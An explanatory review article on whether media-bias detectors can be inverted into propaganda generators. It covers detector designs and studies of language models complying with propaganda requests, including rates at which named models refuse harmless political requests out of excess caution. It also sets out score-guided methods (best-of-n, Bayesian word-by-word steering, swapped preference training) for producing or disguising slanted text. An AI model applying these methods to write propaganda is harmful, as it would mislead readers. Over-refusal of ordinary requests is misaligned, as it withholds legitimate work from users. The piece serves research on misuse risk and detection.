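# Whether media-bias detectors can be turned into propaganda generators

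## What media-bias detectors report and what inverting one means

A media-bias detector is a program that flags slanted or manipulative language in news text. Researchers build detectors because there is now too much news to check by hand. Some run in a web browser and highlight sentences as a person reads. Others are research software that scores whole collections of articles.

Several developers publish their detectors with a warning that someone could use the tool to write the kind of text it detects. Inverting a detector in this way means using its labels, its score or its training examples to produce slanted text. The danger depends on what the detector provides and on what a propagandist could already do without it.

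### Bias, propaganda and technique

Researchers have no agreed definition of media bias. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) defines it as the tendency, conscious or not, to report a story in a way that supports an existing narrative instead of covering the issue without prejudice. It treats propaganda as the deliberate case. The same text could therefore be propaganda if a press office slanted it on purpose, but only bias if a reporter slanted it without noticing. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) adopts a definition by the communication scholars Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell in which intention is also central: a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior".

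Detectors look for propaganda techniques, which are named rhetorical devices, because no program can observe an intention in a sentence. Loaded language uses words with strong emotional implications. An appeal to fear builds support for an idea by making people anxious about the alternative. Flag-waving appeals to national or group feeling, and name-calling gives its target a label that the audience already hates or loves. Menzner and Leidner distinguish 38 types of bias that a reader can recognise within a sentence or short passage.

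Detectors that look for techniques can flag a harmless text and miss a badly slanted one. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) covers about 48,000 Arabic and English news sentences and social media posts, and it counts a text as propagandistic if annotators find any of 23 techniques in it, even if the text is true and well-intentioned. Menzner and Leidner accept that an emotional campaign for polio vaccination is propaganda if its makers chose the emotional appeals deliberately. Menzner and Leidner's list also leaves out bias that no single sentence shows, such as a newspaper's habit of covering one topic and ignoring another.

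Lists of propaganda devices are much older than the software. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) taught newspaper readers to spot seven of them, including name calling, the band wagon and card-stacking (omitting or distorting facts to favour one side). Anya Schiffrin recounts in the Columbia Journalism Review that the Institute's staff printed small icons beside phrases in political speeches to show which device the speaker was using, much as a modern detector highlights text. The worry about misuse is nearly as old. The Institute suspended its work in January 1942, partly because, according to its farewell bulletin, the analyses "could be misused for undesirable purposes" by opponents of the government's war effort. The passage Schiffrin quotes does not describe what that misuse would have looked like.

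### Label, score, marked passages, explanation

Kmainasi and colleagues divide a detector's work into four questions: whether propaganda is present, which technique it uses, where it appears, and why the text supports that verdict. Detectors report the answers as a label, a score, marked passages or a written explanation, and many give several of these at once.

For the invented sentence "The mayor's reckless scheme will bleed honest families dry," the label might be "biased" or, more specifically, "loaded language". The score might be 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The marked passages would be "reckless scheme" and "bleed honest families dry". The explanation would be that these words stir anger at the mayor before the reader has learned anything about the plan.

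Label and score usually come out of one computation, performed by a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A typical text classifier converts the sentence into a long list of numbers, $h$, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. The detector score $p$ is an estimate of the probability that the text is biased. The detector labels the text "biased" if $p$ passes a threshold, often 0.5. The score contains more information than the label, because rewording a text can lower its score from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the label.

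A detector learns its weights from examples. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 3,700 sentences from 14 American outlets. Five trained annotators had voted on whether each sentence was biased and highlighted the words responsible. The researchers took existing models that had already learned general patterns of English and fine-tuned them, or trained them further for this particular task, on a balanced subset of the sentences. In one version, they also penalised the model whenever the words it weighted most heavily differed from those the annotators had highlighted.

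The study separates two easily confused properties of highlighted passages. Highlights are plausible if they match what a human expert would pick, and faithful if the classifier relied on those words. A classifier can produce plausible highlights and still base its verdict on something else. Someone who tries to invert the detector by imitating the highlighted words therefore learns what experts object to, but may learn little about what changes the classifier's score.

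The other common way to build a detector starts from a large language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising. Developers can fine-tune such a model to detect bias, or simply instruct it to do so in a written prompt. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt. Three copies of one model examine a text for biased wording, supporting evidence and framing. A fixed formula then combines their findings into a score, giving half the weight to biased wording and a quarter each to evidence and framing. In doubtful cases the copies exchange arguments, and a claim of bias is disregarded unless a quotation from the text supports it. The detector performed nearly as well as the best fine-tuned classifier on a benchmark of 4,121 sentences.

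Written explanations are the most detailed output and the hardest to check. For *ProBel*, a language model wrote the reference explanations after receiving the correct label, techniques and passages. A detector trained on them learns to justify a verdict rather than to report how it reached one. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), which describes another detector that writes explanations, cautions that the explanations may contain errors and that users may trust them too much.

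### NewsLens

Bose (2026), in *NewsLens*, combines nearly all of these outputs in one system and attaches the inversion warning in plain terms, so it makes a convenient example. NewsLens consists of five "agents". Each is the same small language model working under a different prompt:

- The Fact Verifier lists established events, contested claims and missing facts.
- The Progressive Framing Analyst reads the article as a left-of-centre critic would, noting politically charged phrases and omissions.
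- The Conservative Framing Analyst does the same from the right, without access to the progressive analysis.
- The Propaganda Detector names techniques, quotes the phrases that carry them and describes the psychological effect of each.
- The Neutral Summarizer receives the other four outputs and writes a summary, together with a list of what each political reading leaves out and what both leave out.

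Two numbers accompany the text. One is the Manipulation Index, a rating from 0 to 1 that the Propaganda Detector generates itself. Bose says it reflects the density and severity of the techniques, with faulty arguments such as false dilemmas counting for more than isolated loaded words. For this rating, the prompt in his appendix has an instruction to give a decimal and one example, but no rule for that weighting.

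The Perspective Divergence Score measures how differently the two political analysts describe the article's framing. If $L$ and $R$ are the sets of words in their descriptions, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|L \cap R|}{|L \cup R|}$$

or one minus the share of words that both use. Suppose each analyst writes five different words and two of these are common to both. There are then eight distinct words in all, and the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Synonyms count as disagreement, so two analysts who make the same point in different vocabulary can score close to 1. The number describes the analysts' wording and is at best indirect evidence about the article.

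Bose's main case is a May 2025 article on Kashmir from Republic World, an Indian outlet that he classes as conservative. NewsLens gave it a Manipulation Index of 0.8 and a divergence of 0.615. The Propaganda Detector marked "butchered pilgrims" as loaded language, a choice between standing with democratic India and continuing to enable Pakistan as a false dilemma, and a phrase about murderers who target civilians as an appeal to fear. The Fact Verifier treated the attribution of the killings to a Pakistan-backed group as contested and noted that harm to Pakistani civilians was not mentioned. According to the Neutral Summarizer, neither political reading addressed independent verification of casualty figures or the prospects for a long-term diplomatic settlement.

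This looks like a sharp reading of the article, but part of it may come from the worked example in each agent's prompt. Bose writes that the examples concern a neutral topic outside the evaluation articles, yet they describe an attack on 22 April that killed 26 tourists and India's response to it. This is the Pahalgam attack in Kashmir; South First's *Congress Working Committee calls for unity, security overhaul over Pahalgam terror attack* gives the same date and death toll. The Summarizer's example already lists casualty verification and long-term diplomatic prospects as the two shared omissions, and the Propaganda Detector's example already labels the phrase about murderers who target civilians as an appeal to fear. Either the model copied from its examples or the examples came from the article under test, and in both cases the output is poor evidence of what NewsLens can find unaided.

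Bose cut every article to its first 1,500 characters, roughly 250 words, so a fact that NewsLens reports as omitted may appear later in the article.

He also ran the four Kashmir articles through two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen2.5-3B produced the main results, and the second model was the larger Mistral 7B. Their results agree on Republic World's Manipulation Index but on little else.

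| Outlet (Kashmir article) | Manipulation Index, Qwen | Manipulation Index, Mistral | Divergence, Qwen | Divergence, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hindu | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.773 | 0.813 |
| Republic World | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| NDTV | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.566 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.220 |

Bose takes the match on Republic World as a sign that the scores are most reliable for heavily propagandistic text, but one article is weak evidence for that. Mistral gave the other three articles 0.6 each, and Qwen rated The Hindu, which Bose classes as left of centre, just as manipulative as Republic World.

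A further experiment suggests that the divergence score is mostly noise, at least with Mistral. When Bose removed the Propaganda Detector and reran the Kashmir articles, Al Jazeera's divergence rose from 0.220 to 0.855. He says the score rose because the Detector's output had been moderating the political framings. But in his design the two analysts never receive that output, and the score depends only on their words, so variation between runs is a likelier cause.

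The evaluation covers 15 articles on four topics. Bose found no statistically significant difference between conservative, centre and progressive outlets, and he calls the work a feasibility demonstration that needs at least 50 articles before anyone draws conclusions. His divergence averages don't match the scores he reports for individual articles. He gives an average of 0.888 for the six conservative articles, whose scores average about 0.755, and 0.907 for the four centre articles, whose scores average about 0.82. The averages by topic do match, so the error seems to be in how he grouped articles by political leaning. The conservative average for the Manipulation Index, 0.6, is correct, but it is based on one small model's ratings of six articles.

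### From detector to generator

Bose warns in half a sentence that the system "could theoretically be used to generate targeted propaganda by inverting its analytical ...". He adds that he does not release models fine-tuned to write propaganda, though the detector's code and prompts are public. He does not report trying the inversion, and he presents no generated text, tests on readers, or comparison with other ways of writing propaganda.

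A detector cannot literally run backwards, because countless different texts would receive the same score, such as a Manipulation Index of 0.8. Inversion always needs a generator, a language model that writes the text, and the detector can supply information to it in three ways.

One way to invert a detector is to use its labels as instructions. A person puts the technique names, marked passages or explanations into a request to a generator. NewsLens is well suited to this because its output pairs each technique with a phrase and a supposed psychological effect. The Kashmir case shows the limit of this method, though. If an explanation repeats an example that the developer wrote into the prompt, the person inverting the detector gets the developer's knowledge of propaganda and nothing new about the article.

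Another method is to use the score as a target. The generator writes several drafts, the detector scores them, and the person either keeps the draft with the most suitable score or uses the scores to train the generator. The score guides the writing without describing it, and a finely graded score works better for this than a coarse one. The Manipulation Index took only five different values across Bose's 15 articles, so many drafts would get the same score. A classifier like the one Chen and colleagues trained would be easier to use because it returns a continuous number.

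A person could also fine-tune a generator on a detector's training data, which contains labelled examples of the techniques the detector was trained to recognise. This isn't possible with NewsLens, because Bose used no training data, but *ProBel* has tens of thousands of labelled items. In some projects the generator comes before the detector. *PropaInsight* (2024) describes a pipeline that writes artificial news articles with propagandistic intent for research on detection. A person could misuse this pipeline without inverting a detector, and the paper acknowledges that the same technology could produce high-quality deceptive news.

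The routes also leave open whether the person wants a higher or a lower score from the detector. Someone raising the score wants text with more, or more obvious, techniques, while someone lowering it without changing the message wants slanted text that passes as neutral. *An Interactive Framework for Profiling News Media Sources* (2023) warns about the lower-scoring kind when it says its methods could help people avoid bias detection, adding that the framework's human participants can guard against this. Bose's phrase about generating propaganda suggests the higher-scoring kind. A high score would be a drawback for a propagandist who publishes through a platform that screens posts with a detector.

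### What would make the result usable

A generator will produce text whatever instructions it receives, so an output is very little evidence that an inversion worked. An inversion is useful to a propagandist only if it passes three tests.

The generated text must contain the requested techniques. If the request was for an appeal to fear, human readers or a detector not used to produce the text should find one. The detector that guided the writing is a poor test, because the text was written to get the desired score from it. If the aim was a low score, human readers should still recognise the slanted message after the obvious wording has gone.

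It must also persuade readers. Researchers usually measure this persuasive effect by showing the message to one group and something else or nothing to a control group, then comparing the average opinions the two groups state afterwards, in percentage points. A text that uses more propaganda techniques is not necessarily more persuasive. Readers may find a text full of loaded language crude and discount it, but change their minds after reading a plain, selective account. None of the detectors described above learned from data on readers' opinions. Their developers trained or instructed them to agree with annotators and with lists of devices, so a high score predicts how an expert would classify the text.

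Finally, the text must do better than what a language model writes from a plain request. Anyone can ask a freely available model for a one-sided article on Kashmir, so the fair comparison is between that article and one the same model writes with the detector's help, on the same subject and at the same length. The difference is the detector's uplift. It could be zero even if the article written with the detector is full of techniques and persuades people, because the plain request may do just as well. The comparison is especially relevant to NewsLens, because its analysis comes from a small general-purpose model that anyone can download and that can also write an article directly.

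## Using a detector's labels and explanations as writing instructions

Giving a detector's labels to a language model as writing instructions is the simplest way to turn the detector into a generator, and it requires no programming. The model treats the list of techniques and definitions as a description of the text to write.

The list helps only if it contains something the model couldn't supply itself. The names and definitions of propaganda techniques probably add little, because researchers and teachers have published them since the 1930s and language models learn from huge collections of published text. A detector's explanation of one article is more specific, but it describes an article already written. A list could still give the person control, for instance by making the model appeal to fear instead of patriotism. How useful that control is depends on what the model writes without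 the list.

### What a plain request produces

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three language models for propaganda and ran two detectors on the results. The models received no detector output, and the request did not name any of the techniques the researchers later counted. Although the researchers did not design the study for this purpose, it provides a baseline that any generator guided by a detector has to beat.

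Both detectors are fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model that researchers often adapt for classification. One labels a whole article as propaganda or not. Some of its training articles came from a collection that labeled every article by its outlet's reputation, so three annotators reread 500 of those articles and kept only the ones on which at least two agreed. The detector reached an F1 of 0.98, a score that combines the share of propaganda articles it finds with the share of articles it flags that are propaganda. Dropping the disputed articles removed some of the hardest cases, which probably raised the score.

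The other detector checks each sentence for six techniques: name-calling, loaded language, doubt, appeal to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. It averaged an F1 of 0.82. An earlier version that tried to mark the exact phrases scored only 0.30, so anyone who used its marked passages as models for new writing would often have copied the wrong words.

The researchers took 1,000 news articles, 553 of which their detector labeled as propaganda, and had GPT-4o-mini reduce each to a thesis statement. One thesis was roughly that disagreement over customs is making the Brexit talks uncertain and raising concern about the Irish border. The generators then turned these theses into articles in response to requests for either propaganda or neutral reporting.

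| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged when asked for propaganda | 99% | 77% | 99% |
| Flagged when asked for neutral news | 0% | 14.4% | 24.5% |
| Loaded language, against human propaganda | more | more | more |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | more | more | more |
| Flag-waving | 3 times as much | more | more |
| Appeal to fear | 4 times as much | no clear difference | twice as much |
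| Name-calling | about the same | a third as much | about half as much |

The flagging rates for Llama are fairly trustworthy because people checked them. Three annotators read a sample of 200 Llama articles without seeing the detector's labels. One read all of them and the other two read half each. The detector had flagged 85 articles. The first annotator called 72 of those propaganda and found none that the detector had missed. The other two disagreed with the detector on five articles between them. So the detector leans slightly towards false alarms. The annotators were two of the paper's authors and a lab colleague, and all three had labelled part of the detector's training material, so the agreement mainly shows that the detector learned their standard. Nobody made the same check on the GPT-4o or Mistral articles.

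The technique counts are rougher. The detector agreed well with annotators on loaded language but only moderately or worse on the other techniques, and agreement on doubt was so poor that Jose and colleagues left that technique out of the comparison. Single words caused some false alarms. The detector marked a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving, and one about sugar prices "languishing" as loaded language. The request also called for a passionate, urgent tone, which encourages loaded language and exaggeration without naming either.

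Even with a generous allowance for error, these results suggest that a list of techniques would add little. All three models already used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving than human propagandists did, and a propagandist has no obvious reason to want more. The clearest gap is in name-calling, which Llama and Mistral used less than people did. A request that named the technique might well close that gap, but Jose and colleagues did not test this. The flagging rate also has little room to rise. If the detector flags 99% of the articles GPT-4o writes on a plain request, an inverted detector can add one percentage point at most. Any real uplift would have to appear as finer control over the text or a greater effect on readers' opinions.

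### Which models comply

Four other models (OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) refused the same request, but OpenAI's GPT-4o complied. The detector still flagged 99% of GPT-4o's articles when the model had a standing instruction not to produce propaganda. A detector's labels don't obviously help someone get past a refusal, and if anything, listing manipulative devices by name makes the purpose of a request plainer.

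Although the study appeared in 2026, its three generators date from 2024 and January 2025. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models from eight providers in July 2026. Its monitoring system collects claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. Each week it selects 50 that would do serious harm if many people believed them, and the researchers ask every model for social media posts promoting each claim. The request has four versions, ranging from a bare instruction to one that gives the model an invented professional role. None mentions propaganda or the claim's source. A model counts as complying if its post repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse.

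Compliance ranged from 9.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 44.5% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash in 63.8%. Size did not explain the differences. On average across the models, the bare instruction got more compliance than the elaborate framings. The three Ministral models also made the claim more harmful in 62% to 67% of their responses by inventing details nobody had asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol never did this, and in about a third of its responses it removed most of what made the claim harmful.

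A model can have a low compliance rate for reasons other than resistance to propaganda. When Quelle and colleagues asked for posts on harmless facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics, Haiku complied only 70% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of Haiku's low score comes from general caution about politics. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 88% of the harmless requests but only 24% of requests based on well-documented criticism of China, which looks more like censorship than safety training.

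Developers report more favourable results from their own tests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election requests, half of them harmful. In longer simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation, the rates were 94% and 90%. In the system card (published safety report) for the later Opus 5, Anthropic says the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 on a new election test. Quelle and colleagues instead found that Opus 5 complied more often than Opus 4.8, at 13.2% against roughly 3%. Both results can be right, because one test uses extended conversations about elections and the other uses single requests for posts about foreign claims, and a model's record on one kind of request is a poor guide to its record on another.

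Compliance varies more between providers than between model versions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade people on extreme subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A propagandist needs only one model that complies, and some of those are open-weight, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, which had 78.3% compliance in the July test. Plainly asking for propaganda therefore still works with some models in 2026, even though several leading models have become harder to use for this.

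### What naming the techniques adds

The most direct example of a model writing to a list of techniques comes from *PropaInsight* (2024), which sought to improve detectors so that they could identify an author's intent and the feelings a text arouses, as well as its techniques. Articles that experts had labelled this way were scarce and expensive, so *PropaInsight* used language models to write most of its dataset, PropaGaze.

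GPT-3.5 reduced each published news article to its events and facts. The pipeline then picked one of the parties involved, set an intent that favoured that party's perspective, and drew several techniques at random. GPT-4 wrote an article to that specification, then described the article's appeals, meaning the emotions it might arouse and the facts it might draw readers towards or away from. There were 497 generated articles about the war in Ukraine and 593 about politics, alongside 79 human-written articles that annotators had labelled.

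It is hard to say how faithfully GPT-4 used the techniques it received, because human readers checked the articles only for obvious errors. Indirect evidence comes from a small neural network trained on the war articles, which identified the techniques in unseen ones with an F1 of 0.59. The specification must therefore have left consistent traces in the text, but those traces might be GPT-4's own habits rather than what an expert would recognise as the technique.

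GPT-4-Turbo, a close relative of the model that wrote the articles, was very bad at the same recognition task. Without examples, it scored 0.10 on the war articles and 0.07 on the human-written ones. But GPT-4 produced recognisable patterns from little more than a technique's name, so these low scores don't show that language models understand propaganda techniques poorly or would write better propaganda with a detector's help. Marking the exact words in which a technique appears, and agreeing with annotators about them, is apparently harder than writing a sentence that uses the technique.

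The specification also did not make the articles unusually dense with propaganda. The artificial articles averaged about 3.5 uses of a technique in roughly 270 to 340 words, or 1.0 to 1.3 per hundred words. The human-written articles averaged 12.8 in 885 words, or 1.4 per hundred. The specification let the team choose the techniques and keep a record of its choices. That record is valuable for training a detector, which needs labelled examples, but much less useful to a propagandist.

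PropaGaze has no matching set of articles written from a plain request, so we can't tell from it what the list added. Two 2025 studies compared instructions with and without a named strategy, but the strategies came from the psychology of persuasion and only partly overlap with what detectors identify.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 11 strategies with four models, using the same model as persuader and listener. Requests that named certain strategies succeeded substantially more often than requests that named none. But flattery did worse than no strategy with all four models, and repetition helped two models and hurt a third. A list of strategies can help, but its user has to know which ones work, and a detector's labels don't include that. Because the listeners were models, the results may also be weak evidence about how people would respond.

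In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to change their minds. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.34 percentage points compared with a control group. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, or 27% more. The basic instruction worked better than moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a method based on sympathetic, non-judgmental conversation.

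A better instruction can therefore beat a plain one, but the winning instruction here asked for information, which is not one of the six devices that Jose and colleagues' detector marks. Someone working from that detector's labels would instead have found devices such as loaded language and flag-waving. The experiment did not test those devices. They might also beat the basic instruction, but two well-regarded strategies failed to, which is a reason not to assume they would.

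### More persuasive, less persuasive

A person can also ask for a change of tone without naming any techniques. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) had three models of the time rewrite short texts to sound either more or less persuasive at a similar length. The texts included news with known propaganda techniques, clickbait, election debates and appeals for donations. For each of 2,697 pairs, three annotators judged whether the original or the rewrite used more persuasive language, and by how much.

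The models followed instructions to make a text less persuasive more reliably than instructions to make it more persuasive. For "less persuasive", the annotators' majority choice matched the intended direction well across every model and type of text. For "more persuasive", the match was weaker, and on arguments from an online debating forum it was no better than chance. This may be partly because Pauli and colleagues deliberately picked texts that already showed signs of persuasion, so the models had less room to add persuasive language than to remove it.

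To compare models, they trained a scoring model on the annotators' judgments and applied it to 200 new texts. All five models they tested could make the tone more or less persuasive. Only the smallest, Mistral 7B, differed clearly from the others in its ability to make it more persuasive. A request for a plain paraphrase, with no mention of persuasion, usually made the tone less persuasive. But when Llama 3 was told that it was a tabloid journalist, its typical paraphrase was more persuasive than the original. Its wording was also more persuasive when it played more extreme right-wing politicians than when it played less extreme ones. These brief descriptions of the writer changed the tone considerably without defining any technique.

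These results also bear on the opposite use of a detector, making slanted text pass as neutral. Models are evidently good at removing persuasive wording on request, so a detector's list of offending phrases may add little here too. But the annotators judged only tone, so the study doesn't show whether a slanted message would remain after the rewriting.

Pauli and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their measurements to write persuasive text. They argue that the gain in awareness outweighs this risk, much as training in rhetoric helps people spot bad arguments as well as make them. This is easy to accept for the instructions they tested, because anyone can ask a model to sound more persuasive without doing research. The scoring model would be more useful to such writers because it can rank drafts.

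### Training a model not to write propaganda

In the second half of their study, Jose and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 stop producing propaganda on request. They built pairs of articles on the same thesis, one propagandistic and one neutral, and compared three ways of fine-tuning the model:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the neutral articles and ignores the propaganda.
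- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both articles in a pair, making the neutral one more probable relative to the propaganda.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two, so that the model learns to imitate the neutral article and to avoid its partner in a single round of training.

They then repeated the original request for propaganda, with 250 theses that the training had not included.

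| Version of Llama 3.1 | Flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

ORPO worked best on both measures. Two annotators read 50 of its articles without knowing the detector's labels. One judged 49 of them to be free of propaganda, and the other judged all 50 to be. The DPO and SFT versions used similar numbers of techniques, yet the detector flagged DPO's articles twice as often as SFT's, so the detector must be responding to something besides the techniques the researchers counted.

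This protects people who use the retrained model, for example through a service that offers only that model. A propagandist can still run the original, because Meta released its weights openly.

The pairs themselves have a less welcome property, which is easiest to see in the quantity that ORPO adds to ordinary imitation:

$$\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_{\text{preferred}})}{\text{odds}(y_{\text{rejected}})}, \qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

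Here $P(y)$ is the length-adjusted probability that the model responds to a request with article $y$. Training increases the whole quantity, making the preferred article more likely and the rejected one less likely. The trainer, not the formula, determines which article is preferred. Jose and colleagues chose the neutral one, but a trainer with the opposite aim could swap the two. DPO allows the same swap. Paired data is therefore dual-use in a stricter sense than a list of techniques, because the same pairs can train a model in either direction.

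Jose and colleagues did not train a model in the harmful direction. Doing so would probably bring only a limited gain, since a plain request already works most of the time in their baseline. The propaganda in the pairs is also easy to obtain, because some of it comes from a public collection of news articles and Llama wrote the rest in response to the same plain request. The researchers offer the dataset on request for research and development, and they say their study may be "only marginally helpful" to malicious actors because its methods were so simple.

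## Using a detector's score to select or steer text

A person can use a detector's score to produce propaganda without describing propaganda to the generator. They can give the generator an ordinary request and use the scores to choose which drafts or words to keep. This is inversion in the strict sense, because Bayes' theorem turns any program that estimates how likely a text is to be biased into a rule for producing biased text.

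### Bayes' rule and three drafts

A language model assigns a probability, $p(\text{text})$, to every text it could write in response to a request. A detector estimates $p(\text{biased} \mid \text{text})$, the probability that a text is biased. Someone inverting the detector wants $p(\text{text} \mid \text{biased})$, the probability that the model would write each text given that its output is biased.

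There are two ways to calculate the chance that the model writes a certain text and that this text is biased, and they must agree:

$$p(\text{text}) \times p(\text{biased} \mid \text{text}) = p(\text{biased}) \times p(\text{text} \mid \text{biased})$$

Here $p(\text{biased})$ is the share of the model's whole output that is biased. It is the same whichever text we consider, so it makes no difference when we compare texts. Dividing by it leaves Bayes' rule in its useful form, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

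$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{biased}) \propto p(\text{text}) \times p(\text{biased} \mid \text{text})$$

The language model supplies the first factor and the detector supplies the second. Suppose a model can write only three drafts about a mayor's budget:

| Draft | Model probability | Detector score | Product | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.070 | about 0.33 |
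| Mildly slanted | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 | about 0.47 |
| Heavily slanted | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | about 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.215, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The mildly slanted draft is now the most likely. The heavily slanted one is about four times as likely as before but still the least likely, because the model was so unlikely to write it. Multiplying by the model's probability also keeps the text readable, because the model would almost never write a meaningless string of insults, even though a detector might give it 0.9.

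The helpful and harmful uses of the score differ by one subtraction. A developer who wants a less biased model would replace each score with one minus the score, which changes the probabilities to about 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01.

Bayes' rule can only shift probability among texts that the model might have written anyway, and only if their scores differ. If every draft scores about 0.95, multiplying by the score barely changes their relative probabilities. GPT-4o's propaganda probably comes close to this, because Jose and colleagues' detector flagged nearly all of it.

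There are several practical ways to apply the rule, and they differ mostly in the access they need:

| Method | Access to the detector | Access to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Scores for finished drafts | Finished drafts only |
| Steering by reweighting words | Scores for unfinished text, many times per sentence | Probabilities of possible next words |
| Steering by gradients | Internal workings | Internal workings |
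| Reinforcement learning | Scores for a large number of finished drafts | Ability to retrain it |

### Choosing among finished drafts

Best-of-n selection means generating $n$ drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. A person could do it by hand with a chatbot in one browser window and a detector in another.

If a single draft has probability $q$ of passing some threshold, all $n$ drafts fail with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the chance that at least one passes is

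$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If one draft in five passes, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 drafts will pass. Rarer traits require many more drafts. If one in a hundred passes, 12 drafts give about an 11% chance, and reaching 93% takes 267 drafts.

Jose and colleagues' detector flagged 14% of Llama's articles and 25% of Mistral's even when the request was for neutral news. Someone could therefore ask for ordinary reporting and keep only the slanted articles. This would gain them little, because Llama and Mistral also wrote propaganda when asked for it directly. The method also can't work on a model that never writes slanted drafts, and the detector flagged none of GPT-4o's neutral articles.

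Keeping the top-scoring draft selects for slant more strongly than Bayes' rule does. With 12 attempts at the mayor's budget, the heavily slanted draft would appear at least once, and therefore win, 46% of the time, compared with 21% under the rule. To follow the rule exactly, the person would look at one draft at a time and keep it with a probability equal to its score. That takes between four and five drafts on average for each one kept. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this kind of filtering as the simplest way to sample from a reweighted model.

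In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) measured how well selection works without steering. They had GPT-2, an early language model, continue short openings such as "The potato", aiming for either a sentiment (very positive or very negative) or one of seven topics. They compared single samples with the best of several, with and without a classifier steering the text word by word. Human annotators judged the results.

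| | Matched the target sentiment | Matched the target topic |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 19.3% | 11.1% |
| Best of several ordinary samples | 41.5% | 15.8% |
| One steered sample | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| Best of several steered samples | 73.7% | 51.7% |

Selection alone doubled the success rate for sentiment but barely changed it for topic. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the gain in sentiment to how often GPT-2 wrote, for example, a negative sentence on its own. It seldom wrote about a given topic by chance, so there was rarely a good sample to pick. Current models stay on a topic when asked, which removes that problem. But selection still works well only for traits that the generator already shows fairly often, and those are the traits for which a person least needs a detector.

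*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes selection, or best-of-n, as widely used to improve language models' answers, with a reward model in place of the detector. It proves that, under weak conditions, properly tuned best-of-n is the best possible method for achieving a high win rate among methods that leave the generator unchanged. The win rate is how often a method's output wins a head-to-head comparison. The proof requires a reward model of reasonable quality, and it does not show whether a bias score is a good reward for a propagandist, who might prefer a scoring model trained on readers' opinions.

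NewsLens would be slow at this. Bose reports that it takes 64 to 107 seconds per article on a free cloud graphics processor, so scoring 12 drafts would take about 13 to 21 minutes. On a laptop without a graphics processor, each article took 45 to 60 minutes. The person could save most of that time by running only the Propaganda Detector, which produces the Manipulation Index. The index isn't a calibrated probability, so multiplying by it has no exact meaning under Bayes' rule, but best-of-n would use it only to rank the drafts.

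### Steering word by word

Waiting for a finished draft wastes effort if the draft goes wrong in its opening sentence. The alternative is to apply Bayes' rule at every word. If $x_{<t}$ stands for the words so far and $x_t$ for a candidate next word, then

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{biased}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \times p(\text{biased} \mid x_{<t}, x_t)$$

Suppose the text so far is "The mayor's" and the model gives "plan" a probability of 0.60 and "scheme" 0.10. A classifier estimates that the finished sentence will be biased with probability 0.2 after "plan" and 0.9 after "scheme". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.12 for "plan" and 0.09 for "scheme", so "plan" goes from six times as likely as "scheme" to only a third more likely. Shifts like this at every word add up over a paragraph.

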